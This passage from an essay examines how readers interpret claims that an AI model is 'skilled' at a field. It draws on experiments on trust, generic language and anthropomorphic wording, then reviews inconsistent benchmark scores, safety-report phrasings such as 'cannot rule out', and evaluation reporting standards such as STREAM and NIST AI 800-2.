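Nobody seems to have repeated this survey with current models, but newer experiments have studied similar guesses. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. For every 10 points higher that people estimated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the first task thinking the assistant was right 80% of the time would then start the second with an estimate about 12 to 16 points higher than someone who thought it was right 40% of the time.

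Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as a departure from rational belief, because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since real models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. But people can expect too much carry-over. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), an earlier experiment, found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence against this. A reader with that expectation would take a model's skill at recalling chemical facts as a good sign of its skill with spectra.

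People may also respond too weakly to an accurate score. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, would require. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed, and then a summary of the results. Participants could bid for the chance to use the tool and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, respectively.

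A person who expected the tool to succeed nine times in ten, and didn't mind risk, would bid up to $0.45. At five in ten, the limit would be $0.25. Participants' actual bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. This may be partly because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and doubted they could do it well.

Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two earlier studies they cite found that people thought a system less accurate if it failed at something easy. The disagreement matters for a report on the invented model because experts may find some of its failures surprisingly basic, and it is unclear how much weight readers would give them.

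### The share that "skilled" leaves out

"The model is skilled at chemistry" does not state what share of chemistry tasks the model can do. Generic sentences, which describe a category without "all", "most" or "some", are similarly vague, as are habitual sentences, which describe what someone regularly does. *The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2019) points out that people accept "Robins lay eggs" but not "Robins are female", although only the females lay eggs. People also accept "Mosquitos carry malaria", which is true of very few mosquitos. With habitual sentences, a few climbs a year may be enough for "Mary climbs mountains", but three runs a year are not enough for "John runs".

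Tessler and Goodman propose that such a sentence is true if the share h of cases that fit it is above some threshold, which the listener does not know. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that the threshold is below h is h. The listener should therefore multiply the weight they gave to each possible share by that share, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose a reader thinks that a model can do 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 of chemistry tasks, and considers these equally likely. The reader then learns only that the model is skilled at chemistry:

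| Share of tasks, h | Weight before | Weight before × h | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33.3% | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 31.3% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 30.0% | 56.3% |

The average share that the reader expects rises from 0.53 to 0.69, although the reader has not seen a single test result.

The size of the rise depends on what the reader believed before. If the reader's earlier beliefs have mean μ and variance σ², the new mean is μ + σ²/μ. A reader who considered 0, 0.1 and 0.8 equally likely would go from a mean of 0.30 to 0.72. After reading the same claim, one who considered 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 equally likely would go only from 0.883 to 0.888.

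Tessler and Goodman suggest that people judge a sentence like "Robins lay eggs" by asking whether hearing it would bring a listener's beliefs closer to the truth. This also helps explain why people accept that sentence but reject "Robins are female." Many species don't lay eggs, so a listener could learn something from hearing that robins do. Nearly everyone already assumes that about half of all robins are female, so they would learn nothing new from the second sentence.

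By this standard, an author should call a model skilled only if it can do a larger share of tasks than readers expect. If the invented model could do 84% of chemistry tasks, calling it skilled would help a reader who expected 53% but mislead one who expected 88%. As readers come to expect more, an honest author would have to stop calling the same model skilled. But the theory assumes that the author wants to inform readers, and a developer selling the model has another motive.

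Tessler and Goodman tested their account on generic, habitual and causal sentences, so applying it to skill claims is an extrapolation. For habituals, they measure how often something happens in a given period, whereas the natural measure for skill is the share of attempts that succeed. "Skilled" may also imply a higher threshold. If readers took the threshold to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, the expected share in the first example would rise from 0.69 to 0.83. Readers must also decide for themselves which tasks the share covers, and a chemist and a journalist are unlikely to imagine the same ones.

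### Past results and general claims

Experiments on summaries of scientific findings are closer to evaluation reports. A report can say "The model answered 84 of these 100 items correctly", which describes particular events in the past tense, or "The model is skilled at chemistry", which is in the present tense and has no stated limits. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared similar wordings of 18 findings from psychology and medicine, such as that statins "reduce", "reduced" or "might reduce" the risk of heart problems. The participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and the researchers also collected 100 responses from two AI chatbots.

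Participants rated how widely each finding applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. Findings stated in the past tense scored 0.36 points lower than generic versions, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower. Participants also rated past-tense versions slightly more credible than generic ones, and hedged versions less credible. An author may therefore lose no credibility by replacing a general claim with a result stated in the past tense.

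This change of wording may help laypeople least, even though they read the generic findings most broadly. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read those findings more narrowly, by about 0.3 and 0.5 points respectively, and changing to the past tense also had a larger effect on them. The psychologists' ratings fell by about half a point more than the laypeople's. If people read evaluation reports the same way, specialists will notice that "answered 84 items" is a limited claim, while other readers may take it almost as broadly as "is skilled".

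The ratings are not direct evidence of what people believed, as Peters and colleagues acknowledge. Someone might give a generic sentence a high rating because its wording covers everyone, without believing that it is true of everyone. The two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated the generic findings as even broader than laypeople did. In earlier work that Peters and colleagues cite, language models replaced qualified claims with generic ones when summarising scientific texts. A buyer who asks a chatbot to summarise a careful report could therefore get back "skilled at chemistry" even though that phrase isn't in the report.

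### Human words for AI systems

"Skilled" is also a word people mostly use about one another, and critics worry that such language makes AI systems seem more capable or more human than they are. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), using articles about language models and recommendation systems. They edited each article into two versions with the same content. For example, one version states that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and 815 passed a comprehension test on the texts.

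The choice of words made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive on whether AI would equal human teachers within 10 to 20 years. For language models alone, there was weak evidence that human-like wording affected that outcome.

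A separate group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, and by the end of a single session they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues suggest that the content of a text may matter more than its style, though small effects could build up over time.

This is a reason not to expect much from replacing "skilled at chemistry" with an equally broad phrase such as "produces correct outputs in chemistry". But it is weak evidence about replacing a skill claim with a score, because a score changes the claim's content as well as its wording. The survey also didn't ask people to predict how a system would do on particular tasks.

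### What happens when people expect a better model

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a test of capability claims, an experiment with 162 people. Before using a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, each person saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants and described a better or worse model from the same company for the rest.

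Before using the model, people who expected a better one than they got rated it 5.46 on average on a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, and those who expected a worse one rated it 4.79. After three tasks, both groups' views were more accurate, but the gap had not fully closed. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinions changed, but how well they did on the tasks did not.

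The description of the model had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used, but it did affect how they worked. When inventing funny phrases from sets of initials, people who expected a better model submitted phrases about twice as close to the model's own wording. This does little harm in a word game, but in a laboratory, where someone has to decide whether to accept a proposed structure, relying more on the model could mean accepting more wrong answers. Morabito and colleagues note that in studies where people decide whether to take a system's advice, a change in trust almost automatically changes the results.

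Their page combined a name, a date and scores, so the experiment cannot show which of these affected people. It did not compare a score with a claim of skill, and no published experiment seems to have done so. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) notes that evidence is limited even on how computer scientists interpret and use rankings of language models.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

Researchers could give a real model a chemistry test like the invented one and randomly assign readers to five groups. One group would read only the model's name. The others would also read one of these descriptions:

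- The model is skilled at chemistry.
- The model answered 84 of these 100 chemistry items correctly, in one attempt each and without tools.
- The model is skilled at chemistry, and answered 84 of these 100 items correctly.
- The model answered 84 of these 100 items correctly, with a table of results for recall, calculation and spectra.

Each reader would then predict the model's success rate on new recall questions, calculations and spectrum problems, and on a task outside the test, such as planning a synthesis. The researchers would run the model on all of these and pay readers for accurate predictions. If individual predictions had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a study with about 100 readers per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same probability would take about 400 readers per group.

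The last group matters because a total score may mislead people as much as a skill claim does. Suppose the model solves 30% of new spectrum problems, and readers of the skill claim predict 75%. If readers of the total score predicted 72% and readers of the table predicted 35%, the main problem would be the missing breakdown, and removing the word "skilled" would help little. If readers of the total score instead predicted 50%, the word would be causing part of the error.

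A second comparison could test two exact descriptions of the same tasks. Some readers would be told that a model is skilled at balancing chemical equations, and others that it is skilled at finding the smallest positive whole-number solutions of the conservation equations for printed reactions. Both groups would predict how well the model calculates the oxygen needed to burn a fuel and how well it finds the currents in a circuit. If the descriptions differ only in what they suggest, the difference between the groups' predictions would show how strongly readers respond to the suggestion.

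The readers should include people who use evaluation reports at work, because most participants in these experiments came from online survey panels. The researchers should also analyse chemists' responses separately from those of other buyers. A chemist who reads "skilled at chemistry" may know to ask about spectra, while a procurement officer may not know that spectrum problems exist.

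## What published reports say, and what reporting standards ask

Reports can give the same model very different scores under the same benchmark name. Developers can also describe similar evidence differently, writing that a model "is capable of" something, that they "cannot rule out" that it is, or that they are "treating" it as capable. The standards that researchers and governments have proposed since 2025 cover scores in far more detail than they cover such phrases.

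### One name and several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the text the model can see as it works. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models, since a gap between the 99.9% and another model's standard score could reflect differences in software as well as in the models. A company that plans to run Astra with OpenAI's features could reasonably care more about the higher score.

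Scoring rules can affect results just as much. OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, has one score for tasks completed in full and another that gives partial credit. If every task had five steps and a model got four right each time, it would score 80% with partial credit and 0% without. The partial-credit score might interest someone who is happy to finish the work by hand, and the full-completion score someone who wants to leave the computer unattended.

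A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it with several attempts per task and got about 0.72. If the invented chemistry model had a 30% chance of solving a spectrum problem on each attempt, and its attempts were independent, it would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding the right structure at least once in five attempts. This would greatly help a chemist who could recognise the right structure, but one who couldn't would have no way to choose among the five candidates.

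Two organisations can also get different results from the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a set of research tasks in machine learning, the research organisation METR got a score of 0.51 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while Anthropic got 0.21. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. A single organisation can also report more than one figure. In June 2026, METR gave three "time horizons" for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A journalist who quoted one of the three as "the" time horizon would be hiding the fact that METR gave others.

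Developers sometimes change the test items themselves. OpenAI's report on its o3 model includes results for ProtocolQA, a FutureHouse benchmark about laboratory protocols, but OpenAI had made the multiple-choice questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, accept that such changes can improve a test, but point out that outsiders can't understand them unless the developer documents them well.

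A benchmark's name may also cover more than one test. For example, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, trace the statement "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to accuracy on the advanced problems in MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, in a collection of results from Artificial Analysis. They propose giving every score a path like this, with up to five levels: the family of tests, any larger collection the test belongs to, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark, and the metric. For the invented model, the path would show that it solved 30% of the spectrum problems and 84% of all the items.

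Names of abilities are even looser. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project despite its similar title, proposes a short standard summary of a model's results and fills it in for several models. The card for a small model called OLMo 2 has two results under "Math", 85.1 on the school word problems in GSM8K and 32.5 on MATH, and three under "Knowledge", ranging from 23.2 to 61.3. An author could call this model good or bad at mathematics and cite a row of the card either way. The card for a small Qwen3 model lists GPQA-Diamond under "General Knowledge", whereas the Stanford HAI brief examined GPQA as possible evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Someone who read only the labels might not realise that a claim about general knowledge and a claim about graduate-level reasoning could rest on the same kind of question.

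### "Capable of", "cannot rule out" and "treated as"

Safety reports often give a risk level instead of a score. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's "High" level is for models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to do this. That July it treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. The two ratings therefore don't show how much better at biology ChatGPT agent was than o3, because the model may have improved, OpenAI may have become more cautious, or both.

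Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It had not established that the model did need them.

To illustrate the difference between these phrases, suppose a safety team would be concerned about any model that could solve at least half of all spectrum problems like the ten in the invented test. The table shows what the team could write after three possible results, using 95% intervals by Wilson's method.

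| Problems solved | 95% interval | What the team could write |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | "We cannot rule out that the model solves half of such problems." |
| 24 of 80 | 21% to 41% | "The model solves fewer than half of such problems under these conditions." |
| 56 of 80 | 59% to 79% | "The model is capable of solving more than half of such problems." |

The success rate is 30% in both of the first two rows. "Cannot rule out" describes the evidence, and a team can make it true of almost any model by testing too little. The best estimate in the first row is well below half, so the first sentence is not a weaker version of the third.

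"Treated as" describes what the developer does. The sentence "we treat the model as having reached the threshold" is true as long as the team applies the safeguards meant for models that solve half of the problems, whatever this model can do. The team might have good reasons to write it after any of the three results. For example, it might be short of time for more tests or expect users to find better prompts than its own.

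A statement that a model has not reached a threshold is hard to support, because the team needs both enough test items and good elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what the model can do. Meta once concluded from low scores that a model had no dangerous cyber capabilities. Other researchers repeated some of the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. The model apparently still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's low scores had been poor evidence for that.

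Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds show why a reader also needs the definitions. Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons. The next threshold, CB-2, concerns help with novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but it also wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true if CB-2 requires more help than that, or a different kind of help. A reader who saw only "CB-2 not reached" could easily conclude that the model gives such groups little help.

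Some evaluators tell readers which conclusions not to draw. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute stated that its comparison of cyber capabilities supported no inference about other capabilities. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, but a cyber comparison does not show how closely, so a reader would need other evidence to make that inference. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST warned against overinterpreting the early results of AITE, its voluntary programme for testing models on unseen data, because the first version has relatively few datasets and tasks.

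### Results that don't explain the conclusion

Critics of the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in the first half of 2025 argued that the results mostly did not support the companies' claims of safety. Their main complaint was that the companies gave scores and a conclusion without explaining how one led to the other.

OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for o3, and noted that scores on one were nearing the maximum. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still placed o3 below its High level, and did not say what results would have put it above. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" in making such weapons. The scores it published came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic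 wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern, and repeatedly mentioned that it was less capable than Opus 4. That comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 4 is below the threshold, because the weaker of two models can still be above it.

The conclusions may still have been correct. A model can beat experts on written questions and yet give little help to a novice at a laboratory bench, and the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from models of that period. But a company that relies on this argument should say so and support it with separate evidence. Otherwise an outsider can't tell whether a high score was reassuring, alarming or irrelevant.

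McCaslin and colleagues, from METR, Stanford and other organisations, made a similar criticism the same year. They wrote that model reports often omit basic details of method and don't explain how results informed the judgement of risk. They also describe pressures that a company could cite in its defence. Several teams may have to run and review the tests in a hurry before a commercial release, and publishing some details could help people misuse a model or alert them to the possibility.

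The second of these is a real reason for leaving things out, but McCaslin and colleagues offer a practical solution. The developer can give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and publish a statement from that body in the report. Time pressure is a weaker excuse, because a company that has decided a model is below a threshold presumably had a reason, and writing it down doesn't take long.

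The critics' examples concern models that now have successors, and developers' practice of treating models as having reached a level has changed which claim needs support. A company that treats a model as High has to show that the model is below the next level, rather than below High. The same objection applies to that claim if the report gives only scores and a verdict.

### What is missing from the public record

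Reuel and colleagues measured how much information accompanies published scores in general. They built a tool that combines existing databases and covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

They first checked whether someone else could rerun each test. For most tests they looked for only two settings, temperature (which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words) and the maximum output length. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. For tests of agents, which work through many steps with tools, they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent, and found neither in any record.

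In 180 cases, a developer and an independent evaluator both reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the independent evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

Reuel and colleagues also compared each benchmark's documentation with a list of 28 items, such as its goals, scoring rules and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of them, or about three. Nearly every record had a score, but few had the information a reader would need to decide what it was evidence of.

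For 98.2% of the pairings of a model and a benchmark, only one party had published a result, so readers had no other result to check it against. Among the pairings with results from several parties, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than a 5% threshold, but the share was 51.9% among the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. If the invented model's true success rate on chemistry items was 84%, and two organisations each tested it on a separate random sample of 100 items, their scores would differ by more than five points about three times in ten.

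The figures on missing settings may include some that developers did publish, because a blank field shows only that the combined databases have no record of the setting. The developer may have published it in a document that nobody had imported. The collection also over-represents English-language tests and leading models. The two settings are only a small part of what a reader needs. A developer could publish both for the invented test and still leave out that only ten of the items were spectrum problems.

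The tool shows researchers exactly which settings are missing from each record and gives other readers a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." People who tried it in interviews were generally positive, and one said that it saved a lot of time. Reuel and colleagues still plan a systematic study of how people use it, so it is too early to say whether such sentences make readers' expectations more accurate.

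### Four sets of recommendations

Four documents set out in some detail what an evaluator should do or report. None of them is binding.

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and call the checklist version 1 because they expect to revise it. The EvalCards format is also preliminary, but it applies to general-purpose models in any field.

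The third document is NIST AI 800-2, a guide to benchmark evaluations. NIST published it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The fourth document is *Best Practice*, which ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the European Union, the UK and the US, issued in July 2026 for independent evaluators who use existing tests. It builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the initial draft.

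NIST has since turned to related subjects. In August it released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for organisations that want to design an assessment around their own needs, with comments open until 6 October. In November it announced a further draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and asked for comments. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do when they have a system's help.

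**The capability.** The International Network asks evaluators to define what they will measure before they start, precisely enough to limit their later claims. Its example is "a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions", which is much narrower than skill at science. It also asks them to state what they have left out and to measure any parts of the capability separately. For the invented test, they would have to define chemistry as answering written questions of three kinds, list synthesis planning and laboratory work as exclusions, and give three scores. McCaslin and colleagues ask reports to include the capability, the threat it relates to, and an example item with the model's response. Dhar and colleagues want each ability linked to a benchmark but let the developer choose the label.

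STREAM requires reports to give the exact version of the model, the safety measures that were active during testing, and enough detail about elicitation. Dhar and colleagues require the metric and prompting method for every score, though this depends on what developers have disclosed. Their card for Qwen3 lacks the metric for 6 of the 11 capability results.

The International Network also says that, during elicitation, evaluators should not tune prompts and settings on the items they use for the final score, because the tuning may fit those items in particular. This could leave a small test with few items for the final score. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using a handful of items to explore, 70% to 80% to tune, and 20% to 30% for the final score, which would be about 25 of the 100 chemistry items. A model that got 21 of these right would again score 84%, but the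 95% interval would run from about 65% to 94%, and only two or three of the items would be spectrum problems. The International Network does say that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage. With a test this small, evaluators might do better to write new items for tuning and keep all 100 for the score.

**Baselines.** McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to compare the model with humans and to describe who took part, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the model's. They ask developers without human scores to explain why and offer another comparison. Either comparison would tell readers what a model described as "skilled" is being measured against. The International Network recommends human or AI baselines where they suit the purpose, and notes that these also need to be statistically sound. The sample cards in *EvalCards* have no place for a human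 score.

STREAM and the International Network both call for a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, and STREAM also calls for the number of runs. The sample cards in *EvalCards* give neither. NIST's draft counts both variation between attempts at the same item and variation between sets of items as uncertainty. It also warns that the statistics may not account for other factors, such as prompt format.

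Even an average with an interval can hide how dependable a model is, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Suppose two models each average 84% on the invented 100-item test. One fails the same 16 items every time, while the other has an 84% chance of getting each item right on every attempt. Over five runs, the first model gets 84 items right all five times, while the second does so for only about 42 (100 × 0.84⁵). A laboratory could learn which items not to give the first model, but it would have to check all of the second model's work.

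The Princeton researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 runs. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary because these come from a limited set of benchmarks. They want NIST to advise against presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability, and to have evaluators say whether a claim assumes that a person will check the model's work.

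STREAM has the most extensive requirements for interpreting results. It says a developer should state what results would rule a capability in or out, connect its overall conclusion to the evidence, and say what would show the conclusion to be wrong and whether it registered those conditions in advance. The developer should also report any notable disagreement about what the results mean, predict how future models will perform, and state how much time its staff had to interpret the results before release. A report that met these requirements would answer most of the 2025 criticism. The International Network's guide does not cover interpretation. Dhar and colleagues instead ask for a way to challenge claims after publication, with a named team that must respond and a timetable for its decisions.

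### How far the standards deal with wording

A developer could follow most of this advice and still choose a misleading phrase. STREAM's checklist has no item on the difference between "is capable of" and "treated as", and McCaslin and colleagues say they address the quality of reporting, not that of the tests or of the conclusions about risk. A report on the invented model could give the number of items, the intervals and the human scores, explain how they relate to its conclusion, and still conclude that the model is skilled at chemistry.

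The other documents leave similar gaps. A developer could complete an EvalCards summary with "Chemistry" in the ability column and 84 beside it. The International Network's advice to define the capability first would help, but its guide doesn't require the short claim to match the definition, which may be on a different page. *Evaluation Cards* attaches warnings to scores but does not assess the sentences developers write about them. These three projects and STREAM also have no instruction to consider whether another description would fit the same items equally well.

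NIST's draft comes closest to addressing wording, because one of its nine practices is to report qualified claims. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a small organisation that works on AI standards, praises this practice but objects that it is about communication between technical readers. Insurers and regulators also use the results, and may not know what a confidence interval is. The Box Commons has an interest here, since it wants evaluations to be a basis for certifying AI systems. Still, the objection fits Peters and colleagues' finding that more limited wording in scientific summaries had less effect on laypeople than on specialists.
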